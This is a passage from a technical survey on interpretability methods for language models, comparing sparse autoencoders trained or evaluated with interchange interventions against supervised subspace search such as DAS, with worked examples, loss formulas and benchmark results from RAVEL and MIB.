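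Writing the causal model is often the hard part, because it requires an algorithm for the behaviour before anyone has studied the network. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that the loss uses only the algorithm's final answer, not its inner steps. In their method, PSI, the researcher lists the possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and writes a rule for which answer a swap should produce, while the frozen model supplies the numbers.

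In their example, a prompt asks what colour coconuts are and lists four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown in second place. Suppose the model gives "C" a probability of 0.70 and each other label 0.05. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.85, gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), with the largest value at the position the model favours. If the model favours the fourth position on the source question, the swap should change its answer to the base prompt from "C" to "A", even if the source used different letters. When the base prompt doesn't ask about the swapped variable, the target is the model's original answer to the base prompt.

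PSI pairs prompts at random and uses no ground-truth labels, yet on the MIB benchmark it performed on par with supervised alignment given the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it predicted the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. PSI learns a linear subspace rather than an SAE, but its targets could replace the causal model's answers in the loss above. How much work this saves depends on the variable. For the carry in an addition problem, the researcher must still work out the sum with and without the carry.

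Compute is a larger obstacle. Take a model with $L$ layers and an SAE after layer $\ell$. Each pair requires two forward passes through the first $\ell$ layers, then one forward and one backward pass through the remaining $L-\ell$. Because the model's weights stay frozen, the backward pass needs gradients only for activations and costs roughly as much as a forward pass. The total is about

$$2\ell + 2(L-\ell) = 2L$$

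layer passes, or two full forward passes wherever the SAE sits.

Training an ordinary SAE requires only one pass through the first $\ell$ layers, and a researcher can store the activations and reuse them. Training under intervention can also reuse stored activations for both prompts, but the upper layers must run again at every step because the SAE has changed. In a model with 32 layers, this takes 14 layer passes per pair for an SAE at layer 25 and 58 for one at layer 3. Each additional variable tested on the same pair requires another run through the upper layers.

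### A worked example

Suppose a network receives two values $(A,B)$, which are (0,0), (1,0) or (1,1) equally often. Its activation is $h=(A,B)$, and it outputs 1 when the first entry of $h$ exceeds 0.5, so its output always equals $A$. $B$ is 1 only when $A$ is 1, just as "Lily" occurs only with "female name".

Dictionary 1 has the directions (1,0) and (0,1). Dictionary 2 has (1,0) and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so it represents the input (1,1) with a single latent. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly.

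| Input | Latents in dictionary 1 | L1 cost | Latents in dictionary 2 | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, $\sqrt2$ | 1.414 |
| Mean | | 1.00 | | 0.805 |

The sparsity penalty prefers dictionary 2, although its (1,0) latent is off on the input (1,1), where $A$ is 1. This is absorption again.

We now swap the (1,0) latent in all nine combinations of base and source. The causal model predicts that the output will equal the source's $A$. Dictionary 1 matches this prediction in all nine cases and Dictionary 2 in six. Dictionary 2 fails when the source is (1,1) and the base is (0,0) or (1,0), because the latent is 0 on the source even though $A$ is 1. It also fails when the base is (1,1) and the source is (0,0), because the latent is already 0 on the base and the swap changes nothing. One of its six successes,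 with base (1,1) and source (1,0), depends on the output threshold because the swap makes the first entry 2 instead of 1.

With the error rate as the added loss, dictionary 1 costs $\lambda$ in total and dictionary 2 costs

$$\frac{1+\sqrt2}{3}\,\lambda + \frac{1}{3}\,\mu .$$

Dictionary 1 therefore has the lower total loss when $\mu > (2-\sqrt2)\lambda$, or about $0.59\lambda$. Real training would use cross-entropy, because an error rate provides no useful gradient, so the threshold would be different. A label loss on the first latent would also favour dictionary 1 here. The interchange loss is more useful than the label loss when a slot already detects its concept but writes the wrong direction or none.

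### Swapping too much or too little

Swapping everything can also produce a high interchange score. If the experimenter swaps both latents of dictionary 2, the whole activation moves from source to base and the output equals the source's $A$ in all nine pairs. Muratore and Mathis call the full swap a crude baseline because one activation carries many variables at once. If the network had a second output for $B$, which swapping $A$ should not change, the full swap would get that output right in only five of the nine pairs.

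The training pairs must include cases where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. The addition example from MIB is one, because a full swap would give 77, the source's own sum, instead of 32. The question about Paris's continent is not, so the training pairs must also include its companion prompt about language. Reserving only a few slots per variable also helps.

A slot can also hold too little of its variable. In the worked example, suppose a slot writes $0.6A$ along (1,0) and a free latent writes the remaining $0.4A$ in the same direction. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the L1 penalty for $A$ is still $0.6+0.4=1$. Swapping the slot changes $A$ from 1 to 0.4 or from 0 to 0.6, and both results fall on the correct side of the threshold. Interchange accuracy is therefore 100% even though 40% of the variable has leaked into the free latent. Cross-entropy would still reward putting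 a larger share in the slot if doing so kept improving the output probabilities.

### Interchange with finished dictionaries and labelled slots

The most common way to combine interchange and SAEs is to intervene on an SAE that is already trained, without changing its dictionary. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* learns an on-off mask over the latents of trained SAEs, as Mueller and colleagues did. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also keep a trained SAE unchanged and rank its latents by output gradients. End-to-end SAEs, by contrast, learn a dictionary that preserves the model's output, but their training doesn't use named variables.

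*AlignSAE* trains labelled slots alongside free latents, with further losses for separating concepts and predicting the answer, but uses swaps only as a test. Removing its training losses one at a time shows that a slot can detect a concept without reliably controlling the output. Without the loss that separates concepts, the right slot still responded on 68.9% of unseen test examples, but swaps succeeded only 4.6% of the time, which the paper attributes to leakage. Without the label loss, the right slot responded 16.7% of the time, which is chance for six slots, and swaps succeeded 5.3% of the time.

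This design therefore needs both the separation loss and the label loss for swaps to work. An interchange loss would train directly on swap success, but the split-variable example suggests that a separation loss might still help.

In the same experiments, starting from an SAE already trained without labels lowered the reconstruction loss from 0.041 to 0.026, while the accuracy of the slots on held-out data fell only slightly, from 97.0% to 95.4%. This order would also help an interchange hybrid by postponing the compute-heavy runs through the upper layers until the dictionary can reconstruct activations reasonably well.

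### Menon and colleagues' causal loss

The closest published experiment trains the dictionary on the effects of interventions but uses no labels. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) used three artificial languages: sequences of matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and a fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech. They trained a two-block transformer on each language until more than 99% of its output was valid, then trained SAEs on the output of the first block.

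Ordinary SAEs found latents that detected a concept accurately but did not control the model's output. One latent's activity had a correlation of 0.985 with the presence of an adjective, but fixing it at a high, low or negative value had essentially no effect on the words the model wrote. In the arithmetic language, another latent was active when exactly one more expression was needed to finish the sequence. When this latent was set to its maximum on a prompt that needed four more expressions, the model still produced four.

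Menon and colleagues then added a causal loss to the reconstruction and sparsity terms. Write $G(z)$ for the model's output scores after decoding the latent vector $z$ and running the second block. For two tokens with latent vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a mixing ratio $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Bigl(G\bigl(\rho z_1+(1-\rho)z_2\bigr),\; \rho\,G(z_1)+(1-\rho)\,G(z_2)\Bigr).$$

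Mixing two latent vectors should mix their outputs in the same proportion. Training pairs each token with the token in the same sequence whose latent vector is nearest, to keep the intervention small. It draws a new $\rho$ at every step, so the outputs must mix correctly under partial changes to the latents as well as full ones.

In the English fragment, this produced latents that controlled the output as the grammar predicts. Raising the adjective latents made nouns more likely to come next, since only nouns can follow adjectives there, and raising the verb latents made another verb less likely. Adverb latents also worked as predicted. But when an intervention noticeably changed the mix of words, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply. With the causal loss, the SAEs for the bracket and arithmetic languages had no interpretable latents.

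The formula explains much of this pattern. If $G$ is linear, the output of a mixture equals the mixture of the outputs, so the loss is zero. Curvature in $G$ raises the loss. For example, mixing latent values of 0 and 1 with a ratio of one half gives a latent of 0.5. If the output equals the latent, the mixture's output and the average of the two original outputs are both 0.5. If the output equals the latent squared, the mixture's output is 0.25 while the average is 0.5, so the loss is 0.0625. The loss penalizes the squared function even if that is exactly what the model computes.

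In a transformer, the path through the MLP, which processes each token separately, is closer to linear than the path through attention. To check which path the adjective latents used, Menon and colleagues clamped one latent to its maximum and added the resulting changes in the MLP and attention outputs separately. Adding the MLP change reproduced the clamped model's predictions almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.0065. Adding the attention change left the predictions almost the same as the unedited model's.

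The three successful parts of speech (adjectives, verbs and adverbs) need little attention, because what can follow them in this grammar depends only on the part of speech. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, and determining that requires information from earlier tokens. Matching brackets and completing arithmetic expressions also require such information.

An interchange loss with labels would not have the same built-in bias. It compares the output with the right answer after a complete swap and does not constrain the outputs in between, so a variable with an abrupt effect, such as a carry, can satisfy it. It also swaps particular slots, whereas the causal loss mixes the entire latent vector and does not specify what each latent should control. The experiment is encouraging because training on interventions gave latents an effect on the output that ordinary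 SAE latents lacked. It is unknown whether this extends to a chosen variable in a large language model.

### Non-linear maps trained by interchange

Interchange interventions can also train a nonlinear map of the activation space, without a dictionary. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) replaces the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network $f$. The method maps both activations through $f$, swaps selected coordinates, and maps the result back through $f^{-1}$. It can therefore intervene on variables that don't lie along straight directions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

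Some variables, such as style, have no single output token to train on. For these, Kim's loss uses later activations that normally differ between inputs with and without the property. The loss is low when the swap gives these activations the values they have when the property is present. In Kim's tests on two chat models, the method changed whether the models refused a request far more than a linear map trained with the same loss did.

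Success is less informative when the map is this flexible. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), interchange scores depend on how complex the map is allowed to be, and an unrestricted non-linear map can align any network with any algorithm. Kim's map worked well only in the middle layers, which is some evidence that it was not powerful enough to create the behaviour in every layer. Muratore and Mathis avoid the problem by restricting PSI to linear maps.

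An SAE lies between these options. Its encoder is non-linear, but each slot writes along a fixed direction, so the SAE cannot bend the activation space the way Kim's map does.

### Joining unrelated directions

Linear maps can also pass the interchange test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in which one neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A different direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A search can combine the two and make gender appear to control the verb.

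In numbers, let the activation be $(g, n)$, where $g$ is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model writes a plural verb when $n$ is positive. Both words are singular, so $n = -0.5$ for each. Now swap along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1). The edited activation is

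$$(-1,\,-0.5) + (1,\,1) = (0,\;0.5),$$

so the model writes "are". The swap has used information about gender to push the verb number, although the model itself never connects them. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

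Their most worrying example is the carry in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rotation alone could not align it, but adding a small linear map on two of the rotated coordinates produced swaps that worked well. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was nearly perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. Deleting both directions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model was not using them, but not proof, because the model may have compensated for the loss. The same carry signal could also change the sum by amounts other than 10.

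An SAE trained on interchange may be more prone to this failure than DAS. DAS reads and writes along the same directions, while an SAE slot reads with its encoder row and writes with a separate decoder column. The interchange loss could therefore train the encoder to detect gender and the decoder to write verb number, without needing a diagonal. Sutter and colleagues speculate that even ordinary SAEs might merge two such directions into one latent.

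The reconstruction term offers some protection, because a slot that wrote "plural" for every female subject would distort the reconstruction of ordinary sentences unless other latents cancelled it, which would reduce sparsity. Increasing $\mu$ weakens this protection. Using one matrix for both the encoder and decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues did, would remove the extra freedom, but the diagonal example shows that a parasite feature could still form.

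### Directions that are normally inactive

In the gender example, the direction that steers the output is one the model uses for other sentences. A search can also use a direction that never varies on real inputs but would affect the output if it did. In separate work on interpretability illusions, Makelov and colleagues showed that a subspace search can combine such a dormant direction with one that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation isn't false just because it includes directions that have no effect on later layers, since a genuine representation need not line up exactly with the directions that do affect them.

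Even with a correct dictionary, an intervention can produce a state that no input produces. In the worked example, swapping $A$ from (0,0) into (1,1) with dictionary 1 gives one such state, (0,1). Suppose the network also adds a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A)$ to the first entry before applying its threshold. The unit is 0 on all three real inputs, so the network still outputs $A$ on each of them. At (0,1), the unit is 1 and the output is 1 instead of the predicted 0. Dictionary 1 now scores eight out of nine and beats dictionary 2 only if $\mu$ exceeds about $0.88\lambda$.

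That failure can be read as revealing something true about the network, which computes "$A$ or $B$" even though this equals $A$ on every real input. It can also be read as irrelevant to how the network handles the inputs it receives, because the swap tests a pathway that never operates on them. The loss penalizes the error under either reading, so training pushes the dictionary to avoid it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often produce unfamiliar states. They prove that exchanging single coordinates between activations of the same class will eventually produce an activation outside the region those activations occupy, unless the region is an axis-aligned box. They also found measurable departures from natural activations in Boundless DAS, in edits that add an average difference,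 and in SAE reconstructions. Steering can depart even further, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that typical SAE steering edits lay almost wholly outside the span of the observed activations. A swap at least gives each slot a value it takes on a real input, although the combination with the other latents may be new.

One of their constructed networks shows that an intervention can produce the correct output through a mechanism the network doesn't use on natural inputs. The network assigns an input to class A when any of three hidden units is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input activates only the third unit, so the network outputs "A". In an extended version, the same edit gives "A" in some contexts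 and an unrelated third class in others, so tests in only a few contexts could miss the problem.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a loss that keeps swapped activations near natural ones. For each swap, they average real activations that have the variable values the swap should produce. Calling this average $h_{\text{nat}}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}} = \tfrac12\lVert h' - h_{\text{nat}}\rVert_2^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{h'\cdot h_{\text{nat}}}{\lVert h'\rVert_2\,\lVert h_{\text{nat}}\rVert_2}.$$

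With a small weight, this reduced the departure from natural activations in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering interchange accuracy. On a small synthetic task, a version restricted to the relevant directions lowered a measure of the departure from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting alignment transferred better to classes unseen in training. Grant and colleagues caution that staying close to natural activations reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

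The same term could be added to the SAE objective. It needs the swapped activation, the variable values that the causal model already supplies, and real examples of the combination that the swap creates. The worked example has no real examples with $A=0$ and $B=1$. The researcher could leave such pairs out of training, but without the pair that produces (0,1), they could no longer use the training data to distinguish a network that reads $A$ from one that computes "$A$ or $B$".

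## Testing localization against supervised subspace search

A hybrid's labels are justified only if swapping its slots reproduces a causal model's predictions about as well as DAS does. Scores from separate papers aren't comparable, because they come from different models, layers, prompts and ways of choosing latents. A fair test applies every method at the same place in the same network, trains them all on the same pairs and scores them on the same held-out pairs.

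### The methods and their controls

The site could be the last token of a city's name at one layer of a frozen model, and the variable could be the city's continent. The comparison should include at least five methods.

| Method | What the labels or pairs determine | What the swap changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | The dictionary itself | The slots reserved for the variable |
| Ordinary SAE with a trained mask | Which latents to swap | The selected latents |
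| Probe | The weights of a linear classifier | The activation's component along those weights |
| Supervised feature dictionary | One vector per attribute value | The old value's vector, replaced with the new one |
| DAS | A subspace | The activation's component in that subspace |

The ordinary SAE should have the hybrid's architecture, size and training text, so that any difference between them comes from the supervision. Its mask gives each latent $j$ a trainable number $m_j$, and during training the swap uses the mixture

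$$z_j = \bigl(1-\sigma(m_j/T)\bigr)\,z_j^{\text{base}} + \sigma(m_j/T)\,z_j^{\text{source}} .$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ pushes every weight towards 0 or 1, until the mask either swaps each latent or leaves it unchanged. Training uses the same cross-entropy on counterfactual answers as DAS.

The held-out pairs can use new entities or new prompt templates. RAVEL has a split for each, dividing the data 50/25/25 into training, development and test sets. New entities are the obvious choice for a hybrid, because a slot could otherwise memorize a label for each city. The labels of the test cities must then also stay out of the dictionary's training data. The supervised feature dictionary can handle an unseen city on a continent from its training set, but it has no vector for a country that was missing from that set.

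Random directions show how much any edit of that size would achieve. Swapping along $k$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional activation moves it, on average, by only a small part of the difference $\Delta$ between source and base:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P\Delta\rVert_2^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $P$ projects onto the random directions. With one direction and 4,096 dimensions, the typical edit is 1/64 as long as the full difference, so almost any trained method would beat it. A useful control rescales the random edit to the length of the edit it is compared with. Swapping the whole activation and swapping nothing complete the set of controls.

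### Cause and Isolation

RAVEL scores a swap on two kinds of prompt. Huang and colleagues call the first score Cause. It is the share of prompts about the target attribute $A$ on which the swap produces the source's value. Isolation is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the base's value survives, averaged over those attributes. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the full set of attributes,

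$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\bigl[\text{output} = A_{\text{source}}\bigr], \qquad \text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\Pr\bigl[\text{output} = A^*_{\text{base}}\bigr].$$

The disentanglement score is the mean of the Cause and Isolation scores. In an invented example, swapping a slot for continent changes the continent on 80% of prompts and leaves the other attributes unchanged on 60%, so the mean of 0.80 and 0.60 is 0.70. Swapping the whole activation might score 1.00 for Cause and 0.00 for Isolation, an average of 0.50. Swapping nothing reverses the two scores and gives the same average.

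These trivial scores rise when the base and source inputs often share a value. If a fraction $q$ of pairs have the same continent, a full swap meant to change the country leaves the continent correct on those pairs, so its average score becomes $(1+q)/2$. The controls therefore have to use the same pairs as all the other evaluations.

A perfect score may also be impossible. Huang and colleagues found it hard to separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, with any of the five supervised methods they tried. If the model itself entangles two attributes, we shouldn't expect any dictionary to separate them, and the best supervised score is a more sensible target than 1.00.

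### How far ordinary SAEs fall short

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They tried every layer at the entity's last token and kept each method's best result, shown here in percent.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
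| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Standard DAS trains only for Cause. The multi-task version adds the average loss on the Isolation prompts, which improved the result by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new prompts. A hybrid trained on both kinds of pair should be compared with the multi-task version, because any advantage over standard DAS might come only from the extra training signal.

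A linear classifier picked which of the SAE's 16,384 latents to swap, so the SAE's low score could come from poor selection. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, by Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger, avoids this problem by training masks on interchange interventions to select latents. They tested four public SAEs and split the swaps into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, all drawn from the same 40 cities. The table gives percentages at layer 1 for swaps that target the country.

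| Features | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI's top-k SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Bloom's standard SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| Apollo's end-to-end SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |

The best SAE changes the country as often as DAS does, but it keeps the continent only about half the time. Its 73% score may also overstate how well it separates the two. The neuron mask swapped 89% of the neurons when the target was the country and 12% when it was the continent, so it had moved towards swapping nearly all of them or nearly none. If 46% of the city pairs share a continent, swapping every neuron would also score 73%, provided the neurons encoded the country perfectly.

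Poor reconstruction explains some of these failures. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer-1 activation with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction, GPT-2 Small kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities. But OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of that knowledge and still scored 21 points below DAS.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB repeats the comparison on newer models and more tasks. Mueller and colleagues trained masks over neurons and over the latents of public SAEs, and kept only examples the model answered correctly. The figures below are interchange accuracies in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Answer position" is the correct option's place in a multiple-choice list, and "answer letter" is the label the model must output.

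| Variable and model | Whole activation | Neuron mask | SAE mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent, Gemma-2-2B | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| City's country, Gemma-2-2B | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
| City's language, Gemma-2-2B | 45 (56) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 62 (70) |
| Answer position, colour questions, Gemma-2-2B | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
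| Answer position, science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 43 (74) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
| Answer letter, colour questions, Gemma-2-2B | 61 (100) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) |
| Carry in addition, Gemma-2-2B | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Carry in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

Averaged over layers, DAS beats the SAE mask by 8 to 11 points on the cities and by 22 to 26 on answer position. For the answer letter, copying the whole activation scores 100% at some layer, so the best-layer column can't distinguish a precise method from a crude one.

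For answer position, the best SAE mask scores below the best full swap. A mask that selected every latent would transfer everything the SAE reconstructs, so the gap suggests that some of the variable is lost in the reconstruction error. The mask may also have been hard to train, since the colour task has only 110 training examples. A hybrid has the same reconstruction problem unless its supervision helps it reconstruct the labelled variable better.

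The carry rows deserve less weight because Gemma's results are at chance, and Sutter and colleagues gave strong evidence that Llama doesn't use the carry signal that a search can find. If a hybrid failed to find a carry slot, that might be the correct result.

### Selection with interchange supervision is not enough

The masks in MIB and in the GPT-2 Small study received the same kind of supervision as DAS, but DAS still performed better. Labels and counterfactuals applied after training can only select from directions the SAE already has. If one latent writes both country and continent, the mask must swap both or neither. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that DAS found separate linear subspaces for the two, so an SAE whose latents spanned those subspaces could match it. This is a good reason to let supervision change the dictionary, though gradient descent on a hybrid objective may not find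 such latents.

Differences in training data and training length may explain part of the gap between SAEs and supervised methods. The public dictionaries learned from general text, and on the indirect object task a top-k SAE trained on task prompts came close to the supervised dictionary. The RAVEL test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, trains each mask on 7,000 examples for two epochs. Its supervised reference, multi-task DAS with a jointly trained mask, scored 0.87 after ten epochs. The longer run makes sense for a method with more parameters, but a direct comparison should train every method until its score on the development set stops improving.

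*SAEBench* also identifies a stronger baseline than the standard SAE. In the usual range of sparsity, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns several levels of abstraction at once, performed best on RAVEL. It separated attributes better than top-k SAEs but reconstructed activations less well. Dictionaries with more than 400 active latents per token, well above the customary 20 to 200, also scored better on RAVEL. A hybrid with 2,048 active latents, such as G-SAE, therefore needs to be compared with an unsupervised dictionary at the same density.

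It remains unsettled whether the swap should keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Keeping it is meant to protect the rest of the activation, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it often lowered the RAVEL disentanglement score by about 0.02, and they left it out. The error may still contain the base city's attributes, which would pull the answer back toward the base city's. Both versions are worth reporting because the choice can help one dictionary and hurt another.

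MIB's leaderboard stayed open after the original paper. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team submitted two methods for locating causal variables and made significant gains. The gains came from low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the activation, so they raise the supervised standard but don't show that a sparse dictionary can reach it. PSI, the linear method from Muratore and Mathis, is a later entry that also doesn't include a sparse dictionary.

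### Cheaper scores and the choice of seed

Recent evidence gives little support for judging a dictionary by its activations or its reconstruction error instead of by swaps, even though swaps require running the upper layers for every pair.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares two ways of predicting what happens when an experimenter sets a single latent to zero. One fits a linear regression of the model's output on the latent's activity. The other multiplies the planned edit $\Delta(h)$ by the gradient of the output $F$:

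$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(h)^{\top}\nabla F(h)\bigr].$$

Across four combinations of model and SAE, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases where the output changed, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The gap is partly because the regression read only the last token, while many of the latents were active on earlier ones, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

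Even if it reads every token, a regression can still pick out a coordinate the model doesn't use. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal and the model uses only the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a perfect fit, yet editing the first alone changes nothing. Gradients avoid this mistake for small edits. For steering at five times a latent's maximum activation, they became inaccurate for most of the latents tested, so they are better for shortlisting latents than for replacing the final swap.

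A latent can also match a known feature's direction without responding to that feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial network with 22 well-represented features. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of those features had a matching decoder direction whose latent stayed off when the feature was present, so removing the latent had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, this was true of two features. Some of these latents could still steer the output, because steering adds the decoder direction whether or not the encoder activates the latent. An interchange intervention would detect these latents, because swapping a latent that is off on both inputs changes nothing. Bal also checked a GPT-2 Small SAE, where only seven of 83 concepts had a matching latent and one of the seven had no effect. That sample is too small to show how common the problem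 is.

The best evidence on random seeds comes from *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studied a model that receives a galaxy image and a map of where the survey detected objects. Moving the map without changing the image makes the model's brightness estimate collapse. Kendiukhov trained 15 SAEs, built a steering vector of the same length from each one's latents most sensitive to the map, and measured how much of the collapse each vector reversed.

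| Source of the steering vector | Share of the collapse reversed |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| 15 SAEs | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference between average activations | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1% to 73.4% |

Thirteen of the 15 SAEs did worse than the difference between averages, which takes one subtraction to compute. Reconstruction error did not help identify the good ones. The SAE with the lowest error reversed 53.5% of the collapse, while the best steering vector came from an SAE with worse than average reconstruction.

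Three SAEs that differed only in their random seed reversed 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the collapse. Their standard deviation is about 10 points, so the mean of three seeds has a standard error of about 6. If a language-model hybrid varied as much, three seeds could not reliably detect the gaps of 8 to 11 points that MIB found on cities. The variation may well be smaller in a language model, since swapping slots is a different task from steering an astronomy model, but one training run is not enough to establish that. Random control vectors also reversed up to 48% of the collapse when they were made much longer, so a large edit can look successful whatever its direction.

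### What the hybrid papers compared

Evaluations of the published hybrids mostly test the narrower question of whether supervision improves on a similar method without it. The table below omits the decoder-only supervised SAE because that method has no encoder to read values from a source prompt.

| Hybrid | Main comparisons | How the paper tests the slots' effect | Interchange accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
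| SCAR | SAE without the label loss | Steering | No |
| M-SCAR | Single-concept SCAR models, unsteered model | Steering | No |
| G-SAE | Unconditioned SAE, public SAE, difference vector | Steering along the decoder direction | No |
| AlignSAE | Versions with one loss removed | Swapping slots | Closest: a success rate for slot swaps |
| SAEmnesia | Method based on an unsupervised SAE | Erasing objects from images | No |
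| CB-SAE | Original SAE, pruned SAE | Setting a slot to a high value | No |
| Concept-SAE | Embeddings trained on presence labels, detectors of altered images | Setting presence scores | No |
| ClassifSAE | Top-k SAE, HI-Concept | Removing concepts | No |

None of these comparisons includes DAS, and nobody appears to have published one that does since, so it is unknown whether a hybrid closes any of the gap in MIB. The closest supervised baseline in the table is the difference vector compared with G-SAE, which clearly outperformed it on style and privacy. But that comparison tested steering with rescaled vectors rather than interchange interventions.

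AlignSAE would be the easiest place to start. It already has six labelled relations, a slot for each and a procedure for swapping them. The test would still need a DAS subspace trained for each relation at the same layer, a mask over an ordinary SAE, and prompts that check whether intervening on one relation leaves the others intact.

### Does DAS find the model's own mechanism?

DAS may be the wrong standard if its high scores come from the search itself, which has a great deal of freedom. Multi-task DAS did well in RAVEL with a subspace of about 4% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, or about 164 directions. Specifying those directions takes about 670,000 numbers, while a mask over the SAE in the same study would need 16,384. A hybrid slot has even more freedom because its encoder and decoder directions are separate.

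At the extreme, a flexible non-linear map can align even a model that cannot do the task. By contrast, linear maps in the experiments of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

Linear searches can exaggerate too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from the observation that swapping along a learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation does. To a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose the source differs from the base by (2, 1) and the output's gradient is (2, −1). The full swap changes the output by 4 − 1 = 3, but swapping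 the first coordinate alone changes it by 4.

Training with cross-entropy favours such parts. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of the full swap. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the full swap's effect instead. Interchange accuracy hides much of this exaggeration because it records only whether the answer flips, not how much the output changes. Any comparison based on the size of the output change should therefore show the full swap next to DAS, and should not rank a hybrid lower just because it has a smaller effect.

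An average accuracy also doesn't show which inputs an alignment works on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(p and q) or r". At one early site, DAS seemed to locate the final answer with an accuracy of about 0.78. They then linked each pair of inputs for which swaps worked in both directions and looked for densely linked groups. The largest group consisted mostly of inputs where "p and q" was false, so the answer was r. A feature that held only r would score about 0.81 on random pairs, assuming that p, q and r are each true half the time, so the site had probably never held the full answer. The same grouping could show whether a hybrid and DAS fail on the same inputs when their averages are similar.

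One reply from defenders of supervised search is to test on new entities, where memorized answers are useless. In RAVEL, subspaces from the early layers of Llama 2 failed this test, while later ones passed. Another is to use isolation prompts, which catch subspaces that carry much other information along with the variable. Neither check is complete. A parasite feature joins two directions that both work on new inputs, and a normally inactive direction may also work on them. Isolation prompts cover only the attributes that someone thought to test, so the gender example would need prompts about verb number.

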